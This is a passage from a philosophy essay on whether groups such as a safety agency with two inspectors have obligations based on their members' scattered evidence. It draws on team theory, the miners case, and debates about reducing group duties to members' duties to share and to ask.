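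Before anyone has looked at a heater, a standing channel between the inspectors is worth much less, because both signs turn up so rarely. Over 10,000 models, the extra recalls cost 1,240 and prevent losses of 2,500, a net gain of 0.126 per model. An agency that examines 1,000 models a year should be willing to pay up to 126 a year for a database that brings the signs together, which is slightly more than the cost of leaving one dangerous heater on sale.

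Someone who could read both files would value the first inspector's letter at 10.16. At a price of 2, that person would want the inspector to write it, but the inspector would be right not to. Neither has made a mistake, because they have different evidence about what the letter will achieve.

The figure of 1.21 also assumes that the second inspector does not write to him. If she writes whenever she finds her sign, his letters are a waste of money, since he will hear from her in every case that matters. The table gives the average gain per model, after paying for letters, when neither inspector writes, when only one writes on finding a sign, and when both do.

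| Cost of a message | Neither writes | Only one writes | Both write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.022 | −0.082 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.082 | −0.290 |

At a price of 1, each inspector has good reason to write as long as the other won't. But if both write for this reason, the agency does worse than if neither ever wrote. It would do best with one inspector assigned to write and the other to read. The figures are no basis for choosing which inspector gets which job, so the two can't settle that by each doing the same calculation alone.

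### The theory of teams

Economists study such arrangements in team theory. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation, and its study as a first step towards a scientific treatment of organisations in general. Marschak and Radner (1958) continued this work in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*. In The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. The theory concerns who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules the members should follow. It lies between the theory of individual choice under uncertainty and game theory, in which people's interests may conflict.

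To solve a team problem, one chooses in advance a rule for what each member will do given what that member has observed, and chooses all the rules together to make the expected outcome as good as possible. When a message costs 0.5, the best rules are for the first inspector to write to the second if he finds a scorch mark, and for her to order a recall if she has both his letter and a complaint about blown fuses. When a message costs 2, the best rules are for nobody to write and nobody to order a recall. Letting one of the inspectors order recalls on a single sign wouldn't help, because on average, per model, it would prevent losses of 0.5 but the recalls would cost 1.04.

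*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts that Marschak and Radner also studied what a team should do when complete information takes longer to obtain. In the inspectors' case, suppose a letter takes so long to arrive that half of the expected harm has already happened. A recall ordered on both signs then prevents an expected loss of 10.08 at a cost of 10. The pooled evidence is as strong as before, but the first inspector's expected gain from writing drops from 1.21 to about 0.01, which hardly justifies sending a letter.

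More sharing isn't always better in a big organisation, either. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, study a team in which a central manager distributes resources among many processes, each with its own manager. They compare an arrangement in which every manager knows everything with one in which only the central manager does, and the others know only about their own processes. Under their assumptions, the extra communication has almost no value in large teams. The inspectors' case is different because neither sign is useful without the other. Whether a group's scattered evidence is worth collecting depends on how the pieces bear on one another, and they may not combine as dramatically as the two signs do.

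Team theory is about efficiency, not moral obligation, but it suggests one answer, that a group ought to do whatever it would do if its members followed the rules that are best given what they can observe and the resources they need to communicate. The next table compares this answer with three others for the case where both inspectors have found their signs on the same heater.

| What the obligation depends on | A message costs 0.5 | A message costs 2 |
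|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Recall if the heater is dangerous, otherwise not | Recall if the heater is dangerous, otherwise not |
| Each inspector's own evidence | No recall as things stand, but write | No recall, and don't write |
| Pooled evidence | Recall | Recall |
| The best policy | One inspector writes, and a recall follows | No message and no recall |

The best policy agrees with the pooled evidence when messages cost little and with the inspectors' separate evidence when they cost a lot. This seems to be an advantage, because if a message costs 2, it is strange to insist that the agency ought to recall the heater when no sensible set of rules would have led to a recall.

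A policy can be good on average and still leave this family with a dangerous heater, even though the agency's files contained ample reason for a recall. A defender of pooled evidence might raise this as an objection, but the same is true of individuals. A doctor who doesn't order a brain scan for every headache will occasionally miss a tumour that a scan would have found. If scans are expensive and tumours rare enough, she still did what she ought to have done, at least in the sense of "ought" that matters to someone deciding what to do.

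### The miners

Like Jackson's three drugs, the case of the miners supports tying obligation to evidence. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes the case from an unpublished paper by Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan's 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody above ground knows which, and a flood is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the miner lowest down drowns. The rescuers plainly ought to block neither shaft, even though this is not the best choice given all the facts, since blocking the miners' shaft would save everybody.

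Kolodny and MacFarlane use the miners to answer G. E. Moore, who held that obligation depends on all the facts, but that we may still be justified in saying that we ought to do whatever is *probably* best given all the facts. This doesn't help the rescuers, who know for certain that leaving both shafts open isn't best. It also gives the wrong result for the agency. Someone who has seen both signs knows that the heater is probably safe, and hence that leaving it on sale is probably best given all the facts. By Moore's reasoning, this person could justifiably say that the agency ought to do nothing, although the chance of danger is twice the level that justifies a recall.

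Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that the fact-relative "ought" reflects only which option is better in each possible situation, not by how much. If a recall cost 30, it would still be better to recall a dangerous heater and to leave a safe one on sale. But at that cost, and with a 20 per cent chance of danger, the agency ought to leave the heater on sale.

The miners case also produces a paradox. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", is universally valid. As Caso (2026) explains in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic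 Modals*, they hold that relativity to a body of information is an essential part of what "ought" means. Supposing that the miners are in A adds to that information, and the rescuers can't apply the resulting conclusion when they lack the added information.

If this is right, it undermines one argument for pooled evidence. The argument is that if a heater has both signs, the agency ought to recall it; this heater has both signs; so the agency ought to recall it. Both premises seem true, but on Kolodny and MacFarlane's view the conclusion doesn't follow, because the agency may not have the information that the "if" clause supplies. Someone who rejects their logic can still worry about the argument, because it closely resembles the one about the shafts.

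Kiesewetter's point about the stranger whom Jill can't reach applies to colleagues too. Suppose the first inspector learns that one of two batches of heaters, the red or the blue, has a deadly fault, and the agency can afford to recall only one. The second inspector, whom he can't reach in time, has a record showing that the faulty switches went into the red batch, but she doesn't know they are faulty. The first inspector could instead warn all the owners, which would prevent most but not all of the deaths. He ought to send the warning. But if his obligation depended on the pooled evidence, and he knew that such a record existed, he would have to guess which batch to recall.

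### Advice from someone better informed

The mine case raises the same problem of advice as the case in which a stranger could tell Jill which drug was the cure. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine a rescuer saying, "I ought to leave both shafts open", and an adviser who knows where the miners are replying, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If the rescuer's obligation depends on what she knew before he spoke, the adviser is wrong, and he presumably knows it. If the two mean different things by "ought", they aren't disagreeing, so his "No" is out of place.

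Distinguishing only two senses of "ought", one based on all the facts and one based on the rescuers' own evidence, doesn't help. In a variant of the case, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the rock. He can see that if both shafts stay open, a clay wall will collapse, seal shaft A and send all the water into B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts, so nine miners are sure to live. He advises them to block A. His advice depends on his own evidence, which is better than the rescuers' but incomplete. Blocking A is neither the best choice given all the facts nor what the rescuers' own evidence supports.

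Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the natural suggestion that the rescuer and the adviser are both talking about what the rescuer ought to do given the *group's* collective evidence, which would help a defender of pooled evidence. They reject it because good advice can also come from outside the group. Physicists running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft might hear noises from shaft A, and they too could properly say, "No, you ought to block A." To cover every such case, the relevant evidence would have to include whatever any possible adviser knows. The rescuers then couldn't tell that they ought to leave both shafts open, and their "ought" would be as useless as the fact-relative one.

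The same point applies to the agency. If its inspectors' evidence counts because they could advise one another, then the evidence of a repairman abroad who has taken the heater apart should count too, since he could also advise them. There may be a good reason to count only the evidence of the agency's own staff, for instance that the agency pays them to look for faults and can arrange to hear from them. But that reason concerns how the agency should organise itself, and it doesn't come from the example of the adviser.

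Kiesewetter solves the problem of advice by arguing that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, not on the evidence she had when somebody made a claim about what she ought to do. So when the better-informed stranger tells Jill the doctor that she ought to give drug C, he is right, because by the time she acts he will have told her that C is the cure. If she can't hear him, she ought to give the safe drug, and on reflection he should agree, however much he regrets it. The same holds if she has good reason to distrust him. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because she has the evidence and is failing to take account of it.

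Like an adviser's evidence, the agency's pooled evidence is better than what any decision-maker has. But an adviser has all the information that makes the advice good, and can therefore believe it and offer it. Nobody at the agency is in a position to say, "We ought to recall this heater." The miners' case would be similar if the adviser were replaced by two bystanders. One has found a helmet with a number on it, and the other knows which crew wore that number and where they were working, but knows nothing about the helmet. Unless they talk to each other, neither has any advice to give, and the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open.

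The investigator who opens both files after the fire most resembles an adviser. She can say, on good grounds, that a recall was warranted. But she comes too late to advise the agency, and it is hard to see how evidence that she was the first to assemble could have determined what the agency ought to have done a month earlier. Her criticism is stronger if the agency ought to have assembled the evidence itself.

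Kiesewetter also argues that what someone ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then *if she looked for evidence as she ought to* in the meantime. Suppose that on the evening before her decision Jill has good reason to search the medical journals, and that a search would show that C is the cure. Then it is true that evening that she ought to give C tomorrow. If she goes to bed instead and wakes up too late to search, it is true in the morning that she ought to give the safe drug. But suppose the journals don't mention the cure, and she could have learned of it only by phoning a former colleague whose discovery she had no reason to suspect. Then it is never true that she ought to give C.

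Kiesewetter's proposal fits the agency's case well. Suppose the agency must decide about the heater by Friday and a message costs 0.5. On Monday the agency ought to recall the heater on Friday, because by then it would have both signs if its inspectors communicated as they should. If nobody has written by Friday, nobody at the agency could responsibly order a recall. The investigator's complaint and the staff's defence can then both be correct, because they concern different days. If a message costs 2, the complaint is mistaken even about Monday. The proposal thus agrees with the best policy, as expected, since Kiesewetter derives it from the idea of an optimal strategy for everything one does from now on.

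The proposal seems to lead to a regress, because whether Jill ought to search must itself depend on the evidence she ought to have. Kiesewetter replies that the regress stops because whether she ought to search *now* depends only on the evidence available to her now. But it is unclear where the regress stops for the agency, because it is disputed which evidence is available to the agency now. If the pooled evidence is available to it, the agency ought to send a message even at a price of 2, since the expected saving is 10.16.

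The evidence that counts at this stage should surely be the evidence held by the people who would have to do the writing. Nobody else can begin the search, and until they begin it they can't use what is in each other's files. Team theory includes this restriction. The first inspector can follow the rule "write if you find a scorch mark", but he can't follow the rule "write if you find a scorch mark and your colleague has a complaint about fuses".

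### An obligation that nobody can see

The main objection to pooled evidence is that it can give a group an obligation that guides nobody. On the day before the fire, nobody at the agency has reason to think that the agency ought to recall the heater, so the supposed obligation can't influence anyone's decision.

How damaging this is depends on how much guidance an obligation has to give. In *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, Fox (2019) argues against fact-relative obligation from the very weak premise that a theory of what we ought to do can *sometimes* guide someone correctly, meaning that they can do what it recommends because they have correctly recognised that it recommends it. Fox deliberately does not require that a theory be able to guide people in every situation, since those who think that obligation depends on all the facts could fairly complain that such a requirement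 begs the question against them.

Pooled evidence meets the weak requirement, because whenever the inspectors compare notes, they can see what their pooled evidence supports and act on it. The objection therefore needs a stronger premise, perhaps that an obligation must be able to guide somebody in each case where it holds. A defender of pooled evidence could reject this premise. But the most persuasive reason for preferring evidence to facts was that the facts gave the rescuers at the mine no guidance, and it would be awkward to rely on that reason and then say that guidance doesn't matter at the agency.

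Lawford-Smith accepts a strong premise of this kind. She says in a footnote that obligation must remain practical, and that a man cannot be obliged to save a child drowning in his swimming pool if he has no way of knowing the child is there. She is talking about individuals, but if the same is true of group agents, the agency has no obligation to recall a heater that it has no way of knowing is dangerous. Whether the agency has no way of knowing is arguable, because it could have found out by getting its inspectors to share what they know.

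Lawford-Smith's account of group ability helps to explain why that matters. On this account, a group is able to do something only if its members are able to do their parts. She concludes that the German military couldn't overthrow Hitler, and so had no obligation to, even though it had weapons, training and access to him. Informants were everywhere, and a soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in one and died for it, so for all practical purposes the soldiers couldn't do their parts. The obstacle was largely the danger of communicating. The inspectors face no such danger, and together they are able to bring about a recall.

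This shows that the agency has the ability an obligation would require. That isn't enough to establish an obligation, because the inspectors are just as able to write when a message costs 2 and isn't worth sending.

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people, which isn't an agent, may be responsible for failing to act together when the right action is obvious to a reasonable person and its expected outcome is clearly favourable. Passengers in an underground carriage who watch one man beat another are such a collection. When the right action isn't obvious, they may in some cases still be responsible for not organising themselves into a group that could decide what to do. Schwenkenbecher (2022), in *How We Fail to Know*, quotes Held's passage and notes that several later philosophers have imposed similar conditions.

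Held's condition works well in the carriage because all the passengers see the same attack. When evidence is scattered, it is unclear what the reasonable person is supposed to have seen. The case for a recall is clear enough to someone with both files, but neither file supports one by itself. It would be odd to give the imaginary reasonable person more information than any real person in the group has, so the condition presumably excuses the inspectors for not ordering a recall. Her fallback is more promising, but it too assumes that people can see they have something to decide. The passengers can all see that somebody should do something, but two inspectors with routine entries in their files can't.

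The philosopher Michael Doan, whom Schwenkenbecher discusses, thinks that such conditions let people off too easily, because people can cite their own uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. He thinks that groups often have to inquire together before there is any clear solution for their members to know about. Schwenkenbecher finds this plausible and adds that our responsibilities can extend to what *other* people know. Suppose it takes two passers-by to save a child from a pond. One of them can hardly defend herself by saying that she thought the other hadn't noticed the child, because she should have told him.

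This reply works as long as somebody can see that there is something to tell. The passer-by knows that a child is drowning, whereas the first inspector knows only that a heater has a scorch mark and is very probably safe. But the 11.9 per cent chance that his colleague has the matching sign is enough to make a cheap letter worth sending, even though he doesn't know that she has it or that the heater is dangerous. So he may be able to see an obligation to write even if nobody can see an obligation to recall the heater.

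In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2020) goes further, arguing that what people know, or can know, matters more to their obligations than what kind of group they form. In her example, she and another rider, Alice, helped their friend Jane, who had been hurt in a fall from a horse. They divided the work almost without speaking. Alice held the horses while Schwenkenbecher looked after Jane. On Collins's theory, as Schwenkenbecher reads it, two people who only exchange glances can't have a duty together, but they can as soon as one tells the other what to do. Schwenkenbecher finds it implausible that a few words should make such a difference. She thinks the two riders had a duty together because each had reason to believe that helping Jane jointly was the best option, and reason to take steps towards it.

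Under this test, the inspectors have no joint duty to bring about a recall, because neither has reason to think a recall is best. But if messages are easy to send, each may have reason to think it best that they share their evidence. They might then have a joint duty to exchange information but no joint duty to do what that information would support. The test also gives the same result whether the inspectors are colleagues or freelancers, which seems wrong, because colleagues can rely on an employer to decide who writes to whom and freelancers can't. The type of group seems to matter at least in this respect, even if it matters less than what the members know.

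Blomberg and Petersson suggest how an obligation might exist without anyone seeing it. They imagine two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, outside a burning building with two children in one room and one child in another. A rescue from either room requires both neighbours, and they can't communicate. If each asks "What ought *I* to do?", the answer is only to go wherever the other goes. If each instead asks "What ought *we* to do?", the answer is to save the two children, and each then knows where to run.

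On Blomberg and Petersson's account, several people ought to do something together if and only if doing it would have the morally best outcome available, they are jointly able to do it, and each of them can see the situation from the group's point of view and recognise the action as an option. The obligation is relative to this point of view, but it holds even if nobody adopts it. For example, Agnetha and Benny ought to save the two children even if they never think of themselves as a pair.

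For Blomberg and Petersson, a group's perspective is a way of framing a choice, in which one considers what *we* could do and then does one's part. If we likewise say that the agency ought to recall the heater relative to the group's perspective, even though nobody occupies it, we confuse this way of framing a choice with a larger stock of information. Even if the first inspector thinks in terms of "we", he still has only one sign and a 4.8 per cent chance of danger. Agnetha and Benny both know all the relevant facts, including how many children are in each room, so their case doesn't tell us what to say about people who don't.

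Thinking as a group also helps the inspectors less than it helps the neighbours. When a message costs 1, the answer to "What ought we to do?" is clearly that one inspector should write and the other shouldn't. But the two ways of arranging this are equally good, whereas for the neighbours, saving two children is better than saving one. The inspectors therefore need a decision or a custom to settle which of them writes.

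On Blomberg and Petersson's view, an obligation doesn't have to guide anyone at the moment it applies, as long as people can learn from failing to meet it. Suppose a large man stumbles between two people in the street, and they could easily catch him together but have no time to reason about it. They may still have had an obligation to catch him, provided that they can see afterwards that they should have and can act differently next time.

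The agency could usefully learn from the fire that a channel between its inspectors is worth 0.126 per model. Learning that it ought to recall heaters whenever its files together justify it would be useless unless someone also found a way to bring the files together at a reasonable cost. The agency could have known the channel's value before the fire, since the calculation requires only a rough idea of how often each sign appears and what fires and recalls cost. The best policy can therefore guide the people who run the agency even when none of them can see that a particular recall is needed. If they had good reason to set up a channel, and it would have brought the two signs together in time, it is fair to say that the agency ought to have recalled the heater.

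The two freelancers have nobody to choose a policy for them. We can still calculate what would be best for them to do as a pair, since team theory doesn't require teams to be group agents. But until they meet, neither has agreed to be the one who writes.

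## Whether the group's obligation reduces to members' duties to share and to ask

An inspector who has found a scorch mark ought to write to his colleague when doing so takes little effort. Perhaps the agency's obligation consists only of such duties of its members. On this view, "The agency ought to have recalled the heater" is shorthand for saying that somebody had a *duty to share* (to pass on information that others may need) or a *duty to ask* (to seek information before acting or deciding to do nothing). De Haan calls the duty to share a "duty of exchange".

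Besides the duties to share and to ask, the proposal needs at least one more, a duty for somebody to act on what they learn. Otherwise, the second inspector could receive the letter and put it in the same drawer as the complaint about fuses. The inspectors would then have shared everything that matters, but nobody would have recalled the heater. With this duty included, the proposal is a version of *reduction*, the claim that a group's obligation consists entirely in its members' obligations.

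Reduction, the claim that a group's obligation is made up of its members' obligations, is stronger than the claim that whenever a group fails in an obligation, some member has failed in one too. Reduction implies the weaker claim, because a group could hardly break an obligation made up of its members' obligations unless one of them broke theirs. But the weaker claim doesn't imply reduction. A football team concedes a penalty only if one of its players has committed an offence, but conceding a penalty and committing an offence are different things. For group agents, Collins rejects reduction and defends the weaker claim. Whether Collins is right depends in part on when members have duties to share and to ask.

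### When a member ought to share

Most people who have a duty to share information can see why it matters. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan start with such a case in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*. Uma, a doctor, doesn't know that her neighbour Sam is ill, so she has no obligation yet to treat him. Sam's daughter Ann does know, and she ought to tell Uma. Once she has, Uma ought to treat Sam.

The model behind this verdict lists the ways in which events could unfold and gives each a value.

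| | Uma offers treatment | Uma does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

An action is *good* at a given moment if all the best ways for things to continue include it. A person ought to do it if she knows it is good, that is, if it is good in every situation she can't rule out. Before Ann speaks, Uma can't rule out that Sam is well, in which case offering to treat him would only embarrass Uma. After Ann's message, the only situation Uma can't rule out is the top row, where treatment is better. Ann already knows that Sam is ill and that things will go best if Uma treats him, so she ought to send the message.

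Ann's obligation also depends on what she can expect of Uma. If Ann had good reason to think that Uma would ignore her, she would have no obligation to tell Uma. Similarly, Uma would not have to act on the message if she had good reason to think that Ann always lies about her father's health. Pacuit and colleagues therefore assume that everyone wants what is best, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

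On this account the first inspector has no duty to write, even when sending a letter lowers the value of the outcome by only 0.5. Writing improves the outcome by 9.66 on average if his colleague has a complaint about fuses, and worsens it by 0.5 if she doesn't. He can't rule out that she has none, so he doesn't know that writing is good. A weaker, *default* obligation takes into account only the situations that a person finds most plausible. Pacuit and colleagues illustrate it with a nurse, Rebecca, who knows that a patient is allergic to the drug that Uma is about to inject. Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug, and she loses it when Rebecca tells her about the allergy. The inspector has no default obligation to write either, because the most plausible situation by far is that his colleague has found nothing.

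Like Moore's view of the miners, this account leaves out how much is at stake. A duty to share information must depend on the chance that it is useful, on what is at stake and on how burdensome it is to pass on. So someone can owe others information whose importance he can't see. The inspector needn't suspect anything wrong with this particular heater, as long as such marks sometimes matter to a colleague he can identify. Often he needn't even estimate the chances, because the agency can do it for him and set a rule such as "log every scorch mark". He then has the duty because of his job, even when he is sure that a mark is trivial.

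### When a member ought to ask

A duty to ask has to depend on something other than what asking would reveal, because nobody can know that in advance. Pacuit and colleagues describe a hospital patient, Mary, who is having a heart attack. Unlike Uma, who could plead ignorance about her neighbour, the hospital ought to be aware of Mary's condition at all times. They leave this case out of their formal treatment and say only that the hospital must set up procedures, with rewards and punishments, so that its staff always know what needs doing and do it.

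Schwenkenbecher draws on the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who describes obligations to ask questions, keep careful notes and pause for thought, so that people have the knowledge they need when they must act. Rosen thinks these obligations can't be codified and suggests asking what an ordinarily prudent person would have done. Prudence surely requires more of people when lives are at stake, and more of some people than of others. A visitor who finds Mary asleep needn't take her pulse, but the nurse on duty may have to.

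Duties to share and duties to ask suit people who know different things. The inspector knows what he has seen but may not know who needs that information, while an official about to certify the heater as safe knows what she needs to find out but may not know whom to ask. Because either of them could start the exchange, each may wait for the other.

Pacuit and colleagues analyse the case of Kitty Genovese, whom a man stabbed to death in New York in 1964. According to a story that later researchers have found badly exaggerated, 38 neighbours saw or heard something and did nothing. On their analysis, the neighbours as a group had an obligation to protect her, but no single neighbour had even a default obligation to call the police. Things would go best if somebody called, but it didn't have to be any particular neighbour. One woman said she had stopped her husband from calling because there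 must have been thirty calls already.

If this analysis were right, it would refute even the weaker claim, because the group would have failed although no member had. But it again leaves out how much is at stake. An unnecessary call wastes a minute, but if nobody calls, someone may die. Even someone who was 90 per cent sure that others had called should have called too, or at least asked the people next door. The inspectors are a better example of people who can't all have the same duty, because when a letter costs 1, the agency does worse if both write than if neither does.

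### Knowing what somebody else could do

Sometimes one person has information that only someone else can use. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) studies such cases formally, using the example of Tatiana Tarasoff, who was killed in 1969 by a student at the University of California, Berkeley. He had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic of his plan, and the psychiatrist had told the campus police, but nobody warned her parents. In a simplified version, the danger will come in either October or November, and her parents can take her away for one of these months. They are therefore able to save her, but they don't know which month to choose. The university knows that the danger will come in October.

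On Naumov and Tao's definition, one set of people, C, had a duty to warn another, D, about an outcome if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome happened.
2. There was something D could have done that would have prevented the outcome in every situation that C could not rule out.

Here "could not rule out" refers to C's distributed knowledge, so a situation counts only if no member of C could rule it out. The university had such a duty towards the parents.

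It follows that two people can have a duty to warn together when neither has one alone. Suppose the attack could come in October or November, at home or at the university, and the parents can guard only one place for one month. One friend knows only the month and another knows only the place. Neither knows how the parents could save their daughter, but the two have distributed knowledge of it. Adding people to a group never removes distributed knowledge, so by the same definition everyone in the city, as a group, also has a duty to warn the parents. Naumov and Tao show how to exclude such cases by counting only the smallest sets of people who have the knowledge.

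Even so, this isn't yet an obligation in the ordinary sense. The two friends may never have met, and neither may realize that they hold only half of the information. The definition also leaves out costs. A recall prevents a fire whether or not the heater is dangerous. So by this definition, anybody knew how the agency could have prevented the fire, since it could have recalled every heater on the market. The Tarasoff example avoids this problem only because the parents can't keep their daughter away for both months.

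In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that if a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession *should* determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Because the ruling covers what a therapist should determine, it adds something like a duty to ask to the duty to warn.

### Why Collins rejects reduction

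Collins uses *membership duties* for duties that people have because they belong to a group that has a duty. She defines them broadly, to make reduction as plausible as possible. If a university ought to sell its shares in fossil-fuel companies, a lecturer ought to use her position to push for this, even though her contract doesn't mention it. But a duty counts as a membership duty only if the member can fulfil it by using their role. If the lecturer could persuade a rival university to sell its own shares by promising to get terrible student ratings and so damage her employer, she might have a duty to do so. She wouldn't have it as a member, though, because she would be betraying her role instead of using it.

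In general, if a group ought to bring something about, each member ought to use her role to get the group to assign tasks that would very probably be enough to achieve it. Once the group has assigned the tasks, each member ought to use her role to help achieve it. At the agency, the staff ought to make sure somebody has the job of comparing signs of faults, and whoever gets the job ought to do it. Many people will only need to check that there is nothing for them to do. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, might have a duty to work in Syria but no procedures for doing so. Collins says its duty is then to create the necessary roles.

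Even these duties don't add up to the group's duty, according to Collins. A team of lifeguards might be able to carry out a complicated rescue at sea only if the team has already decided who does what. Without the team's planning, the same people wouldn't know what the others were going to do and would almost certainly fail. With the planning, if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will. The team ensures that somebody drags the boat, though it doesn't control who. No lifeguard has this kind of control, so an obligation to exercise it must be the team's. Similarly, the agency can ensure that somebody compares every sign with the others, even when an inspector is ill, but neither inspector can ensure this by writing letters.

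The lifeguard case also shows that a member can fail when the group doesn't. If Sandra forgets the boat and Sandy fetches it, Sandra has failed in her duty, but the team has done what it ought to.

Collins also argues that a group's duty can stay the same while its members' duties change. The university has the same duty to sell its shares after half of its staff have left and their successors have taken over different tasks. This argument is less persuasive by itself, because a reductionist can say that the university's duty consists at any time in whatever duties its members then have, just as a queue consists of whoever is standing in it.

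Against this reply, Schulz (2023) points out in *So What's My Part?* that a group's duty usually doesn't determine what each member has to do. If a student climate society ought to organise a protest, somebody has to get a permit and somebody has to paint a banner, but we need a further principle for dividing the work fairly to decide who does what. Following Wringe, Schulz also holds that the members have their duties *because* the group has one. Aisha ought to apply for the permit because she belongs to the society, while her mother, who doesn't, has no such duty. If so, the society's duty can hardly consist in duties that exist only because of it. A reductionist will reject this order of explanation, but then has to explain in some other way why Aisha has to apply for a permit and her mother doesn't.

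### The formal case against reduction

Tamminga and Hindriks (2020), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, argue against reduction using a logic of what groups and individuals do, can do and ought to do. They conclude that a group may be obligated to bring something about even though no member is individually obligated to do so. The group's obligation implies only that each member has a *member obligation* to help ensure that the group fulfils it.

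The inspectors are an example of this. When a letter costs 1, the two of them ought to ensure that exactly one of them writes. The logician John Horty, whose work Pacuit and colleagues discuss, compares a person's options by asking whether one is at least as good as another whatever everybody else does. Neither of the first inspector's options passes this test, because writing is better if his colleague doesn't write and worse if she does. The same is true for her. So if obligations depend on this test, neither inspector is individually obligated to write or not to write, but together they are obligated to ensure that exactly one of them does.

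Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021), in *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, prove a related result about an established logic that can describe every combination of actions, omissions, abilities and obligations of finitely many individuals. They show that this logic cannot express the statement that a group of two or more people has performed an *admissible* group action, meaning one that is morally permissible for the group.

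To see why, compare the inspectors with two officials whose letters have an effect only if both write, so a single letter wastes money. In each pair, one person writes and the other doesn't. This is the best the inspectors could have done together, but the worst the officials could have done. Yet the facts about the individuals are the same in both cases. Each person could have done otherwise, and by Horty's test nobody had an individual obligation to write or not to write.

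A defender of reduction could reply that the individuals have *conditional* duties, which differ between the two cases. Each inspector ought to write unless the other does, and each official ought to write if the other does. This reply works for the inspectors, because they both fulfil their conditional duties only when exactly one of them writes. But it fails for Blomberg and Petersson's neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, who can save two children in one room or one child in another, but only by going to the same room. If each has only a duty to go where the other goes, both fulfil it even if they run to the room with one child and leave the other two behind.

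The defender could then say that each neighbour also ought to help the pair do what the pair ought to do. This gives the right answer, but it is the member obligation that Tamminga and Hindriks describe. That obligation is defined in terms of what the pair ought to do, so the pair's obligation can't be reduced to it.

### People who do not form a group agent

If the inspectors are freelancers, only the pair could have an obligation to act on the two signs. The rival views about such pairs differ in what they require of each person.

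Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, takes an example from Collins in which a swimmer is drowning and only a human chain of strangers from the beach can reach him. Collins thinks each stranger ought first to help turn the crowd into a group that can make decisions. Until they do, nothing could have the duty to save the swimmer. Aas thinks the strangers already have this duty as a group, provided that each ought to be willing to join in if the others will, and that such willingness is reasonably likely to lead to a rescue.

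Lawford-Smith gives a different account, on which each member of a group with an obligation must either do her part or reasonably believe that doing it would be pointless because others won't do theirs. Aas objects with the example of the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards, who could easily kill him together but have no safe way to plan it. No guard can be confident that others will join an attempt, or that they won't, and starting one would be reckless. So no guard ought to start an attempt, and none ought to believe that starting one would be pointless. Aas still thinks that the guards as a group ought to kill Caligula.

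In another version, some guards wouldn't join in even if they were certain that the rest would. These guards are also reasonably unsure about the others, but they are plainly failing in some way. Aas concludes that each member must be *prepared* to do his part if he becomes sufficiently sure that others will do theirs. This includes being prepared to do whatever is needed to act together, such as signalling to one another.

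This account is designed for people who know what needs doing but don't know whether others will help. The freelancers, by contrast, would each gladly join in warning the shops if they knew about both signs, but neither knows there is anything to warn the shops about. So by Aas's test they probably have no obligation as a pair to get the heater off the market, although they might have one to compare notes.

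Wringe asks more of each person. As Aas quotes him, a member has some obligation, which other considerations may outweigh, to do anything that is part of a way the group could fulfil its own obligation. Aas thinks this commits people to pointless acts. When a letter costs 1, it would give each freelancer some obligation to write, even though two letters are worse than none. Gunnar Björnsson, another defender of shared obligations, asks roughly what would happen if everyone cared as much as morality can require of them. Neither freelancer would learn what the other had seen just by caring more, but caring more might lead them to talk.

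Schwenkenbecher argues that the members of a group can jointly have *epistemic obligations*, meaning moral obligations to improve what people know, when no member could do the work alone. She claims only that if groups can have moral obligations at all, including groups that aren't agents, they can have epistemic ones. Members contribute by supplying pieces of information, deliberating together, and sometimes confirming that they have understood.

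Confirmation matters because it may not be enough for everyone to know the facts. In one of her examples, two friends each want to go to a concert only if the other is going. One finds out the time and place and sends them to the other, who reads the message but doesn't answer. Both now know when and where to go, but the sender doesn't know that they both know, so she has no reason to expect her friend to come. An agency that required two inspectors to sign every recall would have the same problem.

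Schwenkenbecher says that what each member of a loose group has to contribute depends on the circumstances. For the freelancers, a joint obligation to exchange information usually amounts to an individual duty for each to write. The two differ when letters are so expensive that only one freelancer should write, since neither in particular is the one who should. But they would already have to be in touch to discover this.

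### Can a group fail when none of its members has?

Although a group agent's obligation doesn't consist in its members' obligations, the group may still be unable to fail in its obligation unless a member fails in theirs. Collins argues for this by examining apparent counterexamples. In one, all the drivers on a road are doing 80 miles an hour. It would be safer if they all did 60, but anyone who slowed down alone would cause dangerous overtaking, so each driver has good reason to keep doing 80. Even if they could talk by intercom, each might have good reason not to trust the others' promises to slow down. If they all drive for the same delivery company, the company seems to be failing in its duty although no driver is.

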